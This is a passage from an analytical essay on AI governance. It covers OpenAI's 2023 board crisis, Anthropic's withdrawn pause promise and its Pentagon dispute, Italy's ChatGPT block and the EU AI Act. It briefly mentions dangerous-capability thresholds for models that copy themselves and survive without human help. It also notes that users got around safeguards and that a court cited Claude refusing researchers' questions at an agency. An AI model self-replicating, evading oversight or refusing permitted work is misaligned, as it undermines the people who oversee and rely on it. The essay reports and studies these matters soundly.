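Microsoft could make that offer because it had most of what a rival laboratory would need. It ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had sought those rights deliberately. WIRED quotes a 2022 email in which Nadella complained of spending so much without "control of destiny" and called for a new agreement that would also give Microsoft OpenAI's know-how. After the dismissal he said publicly that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Shivon Zilis, who had left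 OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, told the court that she found the remark terrifying.

On Monday, employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft en masse unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Murati's name came first. Reports at the time counted more than 700 signatures from about 770 employees, and *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* gives a total of over 750. Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he said he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal and threatened to quit unless the board resigned.

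Even then, the directors had their legal power. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were a majority without Sutskever and could have refused every demand. But they would soon have controlled a company with hardly any employees, while its former staff built the same models at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority.

**Tuesday.** Late that evening the two sides reached a settlement:

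- Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, both without seats on the board.
- Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.
- Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as the third member.
- The new board would commission an independent investigation of the events, including Altman's conduct.

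The trial evidence shows Microsoft playing a larger part than it did in accounts from 2023, which tended to describe it as a worried partner trying to limit the damage. According to WIRED, Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two of them. One of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella called these suggestions, but an investor that OpenAI's structure was supposed to keep at a distance had helped choose the people who would oversee its investment.

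### What followed at OpenAI

The WilmerHale review found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and in March 2024 he rejoined the board along with three new directors. Taylor told the court that Altman had been "forthright" with him and his fellow directors. Taylor was not on the earlier board, so his testimony covers only the period after Altman's return. Murati, who worked under Altman during that period, testified that the problems had continued. She said Altman still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

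Several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers left in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led the "superalignment" team, left in May. The team worked on keeping future AI systems under human control, and OpenAI disbanded it that month. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. Rosie Campbell worked on another team, which studied the risks of AGI and how the company should prepare for it. She testified that OpenAI dissolved this team too before the end of the year, and that the new directors did not seem to her to have the same kind of safety experience as the old ones.

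A good deal of this would probably have happened anyway. A group of senior staff with similar concerns had left to found Anthropic in 2021, before Altman's dismissal. Leike blamed his departure on the company's priorities and his team's struggle for computing power. Sutskever said in his deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. His departure is the hardest to separate from the dismissal, however. He and Brockman had once been "joined at the hip", in Brockman's words, and an OpenAI lawyer told the court that the two sides had remained estranged ever since. It is hard to believe that OpenAI would have lost its chief scientist in May 2024 without the events of November 2023.

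Sutskever's new company is called Safe Superintelligence. Murati left in September 2024 and founded another developer, Thinking Machines Lab. Investors put billions of dollars into the two companies. In most versions of the race models, more competitors mean more risk, so critics can fairly count these companies as a harm of the dismissal if it led to them. But Murati stayed for ten months after Altman's return, and investors in those years were eager to fund almost any well-known researcher who wanted to start a laboratory.

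OpenAI's legal structure changed as well. In December 2024 it proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit would have held shares in the corporation but no longer controlled it. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both states supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object. The recapitalisation in October 2025 abolished the caps on profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, and Microsoft received about 27%.

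The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, obtained binding conditions in return for not opposing the deal. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. Within a year, the Foundation also had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

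David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that in both 2023 and 2025 the non-profit gave up a lot of value without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer answered that the non-profit's stake was worth about $200 billion. This answer addressed the non-profit's finances but not its control over the company, which had been the old board's problem.

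### Did the dismissal speed up AI?

The argument that Altman's dismissal backfired is roughly that a sceptical board could slow OpenAI down before November 2023, but afterwards the sceptics were gone, the safety researchers left too, and Altman knew that no board would dare to dismiss him again. On this view, OpenAI could therefore move faster, and its competitors had to keep up.

People who make this argument can cite, as suggestive evidence, a speed-up in AI progress around April 2024, five months after the dismissal. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research institute Epoch AI found that the best score of any model on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose by about 15 points a year after that date, compared with roughly 8 before, an increase of about 90%.

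The break in the trend came five months after the board's vote, too soon for the vote to have caused it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so testing and preparation took seven months. Before the board voted, companies had already planned, funded and in some cases started training the models they released in spring 2024. The date of the break is also estimated from a fairly small number of leading models, so the real change may have come some months earlier or later.

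Epoch itself mentions a more likely explanation for the faster trend. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. But the company's researchers had published an important step towards such models, a method for checking each line of a mathematical solution, in May 2023. Sutskever was a co-author, and he and Altman still sat on the same board at the time.

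The index also follows whichever company is in front. If the old directors had been slowing OpenAI down, removing them should have helped it pull ahead of developers whose boards had stayed in place. Instead, OpenAI lost ground in the months after the dismissal. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on a popular public ranking in March 2024. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots, planned for November 2023, opened in January 2024, a small delay that the company blamed on unexpected events. This comparison is too rough to show that the dismissal slowed OpenAI down, but it doesn't support the claim that the dismissal sped it up.

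A weaker version of the argument is that the dismissal made OpenAI less careful, rather than faster. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. The old board might have objected if it had known. But by Murati's account, Altman had also tried to get around a safety review before the dismissal, and the directors in 2022 had not known that ChatGPT was coming. The hurried testing in 2024 looks like a continuation of these earlier practices. Showing that OpenAI became less careful would require a record of its safety reviews from before and after November 2023.

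### How much power did the board lose?

The critics have a better case on oversight itself. Directors who wanted to supervise Altman more closely lost their seats within a week, and he was back on the board in less than four months. How much oversight OpenAI lost as a result depends on how much power the old board really had.

The board may have had power only on paper. The non-profit legally controlled the company, but OpenAI could not train a model without its staff and Microsoft's computers, and it could lose both. If so, the dismissal revealed the board's weakness but did not cause it, and is better described as a failure than as a backfire. The majority that dismissed Altman may not have lasted long anyway. Altman had been discussing Toner's removal from the board that autumn, and Sutskever had at one point supported it. If she had been removed, one more departure or one new director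 friendly to Altman would have ended the majority.

The directors still had some bargaining power even after nearly the whole company had turned against them. In the settlement, they kept Altman off the board for a time, kept D'Angelo on it, and got an investigation. An unused threat of dismissal also has some value, because a chief executive who isn't sure of surviving it has a reason to keep his directors content. That threat was weaker after November 2023, because Altman could be much surer of surviving it.

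Others blame the execution, and Sutskever is now one of them. He told the court that the process was rushed, his colleagues lacked experience and they had taken poor legal advice. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he never got a clear account of what Altman had been less than candid about. The memo suggested that the board talk to several named employees, but Sutskever could not recall discussing this with the other directors. Nobody prepared Microsoft. Above all, the directors made Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the decision. If she had told the staff on Friday what she told the court in 2026, fewer might have signed the letter.

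But the directors had reasons for haste and secrecy. Sutskever sent them a self-deleting memo and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Altman would almost certainly have heard about a month of interviews with senior staff, and could then have used the time to win over a director. Better preparation would also not have changed the share sale or Microsoft's offer, so a competent board might still have lost, though its odds would have been better.

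Without the dismissal there would have been no WilmerHale review and much less testimony about Altman's honesty, but it is harder to show that these disclosures strengthened later oversight. The witnesses testified at trial in 2026, months after the attorneys general had set their conditions for the restructuring, so their testimony cannot have influenced those conditions. Jennings and Bonta had authority over the restructuring in any case, and former employees and charities had been urging them to use it. The events of 2023 probably made it harder for OpenAI to argue that it needed no outside supervision, but no public record shows that the attorneys general would have asked for less without them.

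On the evidence so far, the dismissal backfired by the directors' own measure for at least a year or two, though by less than it seems if they were about to lose their majority anyway. Since October 2025 the outcome has been less clear. The power to halt a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because the committee can stop a model without removing someone the staff would follow to another company. OpenAI announced its 2026 pauses as the company's own decisions, so they are a poor test of that power. A better test would be a release that management wants and the committee opposes. Employees with shares to sell would then again have a reason to side with management.

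## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic tried to restrain itself in advance, whereas OpenAI's directors tried to restrain their company against the will of its staff and investors. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models could do. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe.

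### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began as a set of if-then commitments. The idea came from ARC Evals, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2023) modelled its version loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a degree of danger with the precautions the company must take.

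Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model at that level might give someone information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

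Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals were unlikely to get past, and if that security was not ready, training had to stop. It could release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Thorough tests take a long time, and a model keeps improving during training, so Anthropic might discover a dangerous ability too late. To reduce this risk, it measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to set the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If danger began at 600 units, for example, the warning would come at about 100. A model that just avoided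 the warning, at 99 units, would be tested again by 396, well before it reached 600.

Anthropic hoped the policy would also affect other companies. It said in its announcement that if all frontier developers adopted such rules, competition might produce a "race to the top", because each would have to solve its safety problems before building its next model. Anthropic (2026) later described other hopes for the policy. Governments might turn the voluntary policies into law, and when a model crossed a threshold, the company could use the test results to persuade others that the danger was real. Anthropic also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the precautions became too hard for one company.

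Anthropic advertised the promise to pause more than any other part of its RSP. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's changelog shows that it had loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and began writing a case for each model, because its most accurate tests changed too often. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards and that few employees could steal a model. It first activated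 ASL-3 safeguards that month.

The promise to pause remained in place through all of this until version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

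Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. First, if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

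These conditions don't cover the case people worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic then has no significant lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures, so neither promise applies. The company may still choose to pause, as it did with some of its work later in 2026 without the old promise in place.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a model partly because others already impose similar risks, it must explain the comparison and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on changes to the policy. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut a lot from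 the public version. Anthropic decides which models are highly capable and picks the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when it issued version 3.4.

### Clauses about competitors

Safety policies had made exceptions for competition before version 3.0. By May 2025 Anthropic had added a footnote to its policy allowing it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without any. OpenAI had put a similar clause in the main text of its Preparedness Framework a month earlier. The table compares what each company allowed itself to do and its remaining obligations to the public if it did so.

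| Policy | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | Remaining duties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No change, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe | Consult governments and, as far as possible, publish the reasons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards after confirming what the rival has done | Say so publicly, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
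| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower its safeguards, even if the rival is only about to cross the threshold | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No promise to delay, unless it has a significant lead | Publish its reasoning and get the approval of its board and trust |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote in one respect. It requires OpenAI to remain safer than the company it is reacting to, so two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But this is a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

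### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that newer models are out before they end.

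The second reason was that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had expected governments to act as the dangers became visible. Finally, no company might be able to take some of the precautions for later levels alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report, according to which security that could stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

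Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. It says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since quietly changing its thresholds would have made the company harder to criticise.

The best reply to the argument about competition is in the 2023 policy, where Anthropic wrote that a model's safety level should not depend on how dangerous other companies' models were, because that would lead to a "race to the bottom". Anthropic knew about competition when it promised to pause, and such a promise is only worth making if it holds when pausing hurts the company. The three reasons also support different changes. Ambiguous tests are a reason to write clearer thresholds, and impossible security standards are a reason to rewrite them. Only the argument about competition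 is a reason to make the pause depend on the size of a company's lead.

### A promise that costs most when it is needed

In 2023 the promise required almost nothing of Anthropic, because no model was near ASL-3. By 2025 the company had to pay for security and for classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, at a cost it called reasonable. The next levels might have forced it to stop development altogether. A company therefore gets credit for such a promise when it makes it, but the burden comes later, when it has more investors and closer rivals.

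The benefit of a pause also depends on how far ahead the company is. Suppose a company needs six months to build its safeguards, and its nearest rival keeps working without any. If the company leads by ten months, the pause delays the first dangerous model by six months, and the company is still four months ahead. If it leads by one month, the rival builds the first dangerous model only one month later than the company would have, and the company ends up five months behind. So the pause never delays the first dangerous model by more than the company's lead, and a smaller lead leaves the company in a worse position afterward.

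That is a good argument for some kind of condition. A company with such a condition would act like the careful leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is as safe as its lead allows. But Anthropic didn't put a number on "significant lead", and the people who judge whether it has one work for a company that would lose money by pausing.

The other problem arises if every company adopts the same text. Suppose two careful developers are level with each other and cannot yet show that their models are safe. The first promise does not apply because neither has a lead, and the second does not apply because neither can point to a rival with strong safety measures. Both may continue, although each would have been willing to stop if the other had. A promise to pause whenever the other company verifiably pauses would avoid this, but it would require checking on a competitor.

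### Did the promise do any harm?

The withdrawal doesn't show that the promise backfired. Three claims of harm or benefit would change this assessment if true, but there is little evidence for any of them.

The first argument is that the policy gave false assurance. Anthropic did tell a government that the pause was its most notable commitment, and it dropped the promise to define the next level only weeks before it activated ASL-3. People who joined the company or supported it because of the 2023 text have reason to feel misled. But no public evidence shows that anyone left a danger in place because the policy reassured them. Anthropic also put real precautions in place at ASL-3 when it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. Under version 3.0, it has to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, which should make false assurance less likely if it does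 so honestly.

Voluntary promises may have delayed legislation by making it look unnecessary, but the RSP in particular is harder to blame, because leading developers had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy. Some legislatures did act later. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute on AI policy, describes frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic makes the same claim. According to Anthropic, these laws require developers to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Lawmakers thus adopted the part of the policy that companies could accept most easily, which is much weaker than a duty to stop if the plan fails.

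The case that other companies copied Anthropic's policy is stronger. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and both resemble the RSP. But ARC Evals had been developing the idea before Anthropic used it, and the British government was encouraging companies to adopt such policies in autumn 2023. Both companies would probably have published something without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later and in vaguer terms. Anthropic also says that some companies have since built bioweapon classifiers like its own. These would matter more than the published policies, since a classifier blocks dangerous answers whether or not a company keeps its promises, but the companies had their own reasons to want one.

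The promise to pause looks like a failure on its main measure, since it does not appear to have slowed frontier AI development. Anthropic also withdrew it before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be hardest. The rest of the policy did somewhat better. Anthropic says it built stronger safeguards to comply with it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up a different restraint. It sold Claude to the American military under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The military was already using the model in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites Al Jazeera as reporting that this included the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the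 Department of War, wanted to be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they have bought.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk". According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, officials had previously reserved that label for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which also stood to lose a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

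Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, saw a contradiction in the government treating the company as essential to national security and then as a threat to it.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, and she called the measures "illegal and baseless". She wrote that the government remained free to buy AI elsewhere.

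The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The statute in the California case requires a bad motive. The majority in Washington held that the statute in its case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires only a reasonable belief that the product is a risk. The judges pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. They had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought that only its conduct mattered.

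The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, though the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

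### Did a rival take the work?

The dispute is a fairly direct test of displacement, because Anthropic kept a limit and the Pentagon went to another developer. Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

The military took time to change suppliers after the announcement. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relies on CNBC's reporting, says that the military was still using Anthropic's models to support its operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. By November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for uses Anthropic prohibits.

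So Anthropic got what it asked for regarding its own product. Whether it made the two uses less likely overall depends on OpenAI's contract, which Sam Altman said also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those terms are as strict as Anthropic's and OpenAI enforces them, the contract went to a rival without allowing the forbidden uses. If they only repeat what the law already requires, Anthropic's refusal did little more than change the supplier. Outsiders can't tell which is true without seeing how the military uses the system.

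Even if rivals fully replaced Anthropic here, that would not prove that a pause has the same effect. A company that refuses a customer can keep training models, so it loses sales without falling behind its rivals in development. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure. Investors still backed the company when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, which Adevărul describes as the largest sum any company has raised in a stock market listing.

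The refusal also won Anthropic some support. In the days after the ban, Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps, though chart position does not measure how many of those users stayed or paid. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in October the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. But a think tank close to Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

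The stronger claim of backfire concerns other developers. Before the dispute, the Pentagon used a model with limits set by its maker. In September, an appeals court accepted that such limits can themselves be a reason to exclude the maker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges relied on refusals that Anthropic had since fixed and on its theoretical ability to change Claude through updates. Most developers train their models to refuse some requests and can update them, so the same reasoning could apply to nearly all of them. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, a developer that wants military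 contracts will have a reason to offer weaker limits than it would have before Anthropic refused.

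## Italy's block on ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because it was a customer, whereas a regulator can close a whole market to a developer. Italy blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and the European Union (EU) has since given itself similar powers over the most capable models through its AI Act. Critics say the block and the Act hurt Europeans without making AI any safer.

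### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the fault could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry, and on 30 March its president issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy until the inquiry ended.

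The authority based its order on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list the authority's four findings. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training models on that data. ChatGPT gave out false information about people. Nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's terms barred them from the service. The software fault prompted the inquiry, but the findings mostly concerned how OpenAI had built and launched the product.

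A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April. Six days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set out nine measures and offered to suspend the block once OpenAI had carried out the first seven. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so, and ChatGPT was back the same day, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

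The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, describes how the company responded to each demand. The main ones were these:

| What the authority ordered | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|
| Explain how personal data trains the models | Published a privacy policy that covers training |
| Let people object to the use of their data | Added an online form, open to users across Europe |
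| Correct false statements about people, or delete the data if correction is impossible | Took requests by form and email, and went on studying correction |
| Stop citing a contract with users as the legal basis for training | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Turn away minors on the basis of their stated age | Turned away under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
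| Start verifying ages by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, on 29 September |
| Agree a public information campaign with the authority and run it by 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without the authority's agreement |

Some of these changes were modest. A child could pass the age check by typing a false date of birth, and OpenAI had not found a way to stop the model from repeating a false claim about someone. But people across Europe could now ask OpenAI not to train on their data.

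### Would OpenAI have made the changes anyway?

OpenAI was evidently preparing for European privacy law before Italy's order. It had drafted an assessment of ChatGPT's effect on privacy by 24 February 2023, and it incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the order. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that a regulator forced OpenAI to change ChatGPT. But it goes too far in saying that the wider European investigations pushed OpenAI to set up a European office, and that OpenAI would not have done so voluntarily.

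Still, Italians had used ChatGPT for four months without these protections, and OpenAI introduced them within 17 days of receiving the list. Two more measures fell due after the service returned. OpenAI took until the end of September to choose a supplier for age verification, and the authority never accepted its information campaign. Those two were harder to carry out, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI does seem to have moved faster while it was losing Italian users. The block probably brought the basic protections forward by some months. By the authority's own standard, compliance with privacy law, it was a partial success.

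### What happened to Italian programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) present the best-known evidence against the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, from 27 March to 11 April 2023. 1,786 users were in Italy, and the rest were in Austria and France, where ChatGPT remained available. If output fell in Italy but not in the other two countries, the block was the likely cause.

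Their main result is that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered. They measured output as the chance that a user published a release, a finished version of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, that chance was normally about 2.4% a day, and the block lowered it by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The researchers found no significant difference over the next three business days.

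The 50% figure exaggerates the damage. Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured total activity, changes to code and a broader index of output, and none of these changed significantly. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. At the normal rate, the roughly 960 Italians in the sample who did list one would have published about 46 releases over the two days, counting at most one per user per day, so the estimated loss is about 23. The true fall could plausibly have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

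Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were evading the block, comparing Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day after the block, Google searches for tools that hide a user's location rose by 52 percentage points on the study's scale, and over the whole week they were about 21 points higher than expected. Use of one such tool rose by about 9% on one measure and hardly at all on another. They suggest that programmers lost time looking for a way round the block and then went back to work. The timing fits this explanation, but the data do not show whether the people who searched were the ones who published fewer releases.

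For those four weeks, the block did not protect users who got round it, because OpenAI went on processing their data without the new protections. The lost releases were a side effect. The study contains nothing on the pace of AI development, so it is not evidence that restraint speeds up AI or slows it. There is little reason to expect an effect, since OpenAI's researchers worked in the United States and could continue as before.

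### How the authority lost its fine

The inquiry continued after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign across Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision.

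The judge ruled that the case should have moved to Ireland once Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main office. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. The Irish recognition came on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Italian authority opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it decided on the fine.

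The Italian authority had argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the material on continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. Under joint guidance that European regulators issued in 2019, any case without a final decision goes to the new lead authority. The court also reasoned that a judge would otherwise have to examine the infringements just to determine which authority could investigate them (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026).

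Lawyers disagree about what happens next. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. In the commentary *Establish, Then Escape?*, legal scholars doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there. If it can't, no authority can. The scholars give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no office in the EU. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop all of these cases by opening an EU office shortly before the first fine.

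The block did not cause the Italian authority's later defeat in court, although it can look as if the regulator lost power by using it. OpenAI had created the Irish company before the order, and most companies of its size would eventually have sought a single European regulator. The authority lost because it took 19 months to move from an emergency order to a fine. The judgment did not overturn the 2023 block, and the GDPR still lets national authorities take urgent temporary measures. After blocking ChatGPT, Italy also blocked DeepSeek. The authority therefore kept the emergency power it had used to change ChatGPT, though it lost the fine, which had not yet changed anything. In March 2026 it was still considering an appeal.

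### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act is meant to avoid several of these problems. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so developers cannot escape a case by opening an office in another member state. The rules also apply before anything has gone wrong.

The strictest of them cover models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk in any model above the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A common estimate of the operations used in training is

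*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. By this estimate, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens.

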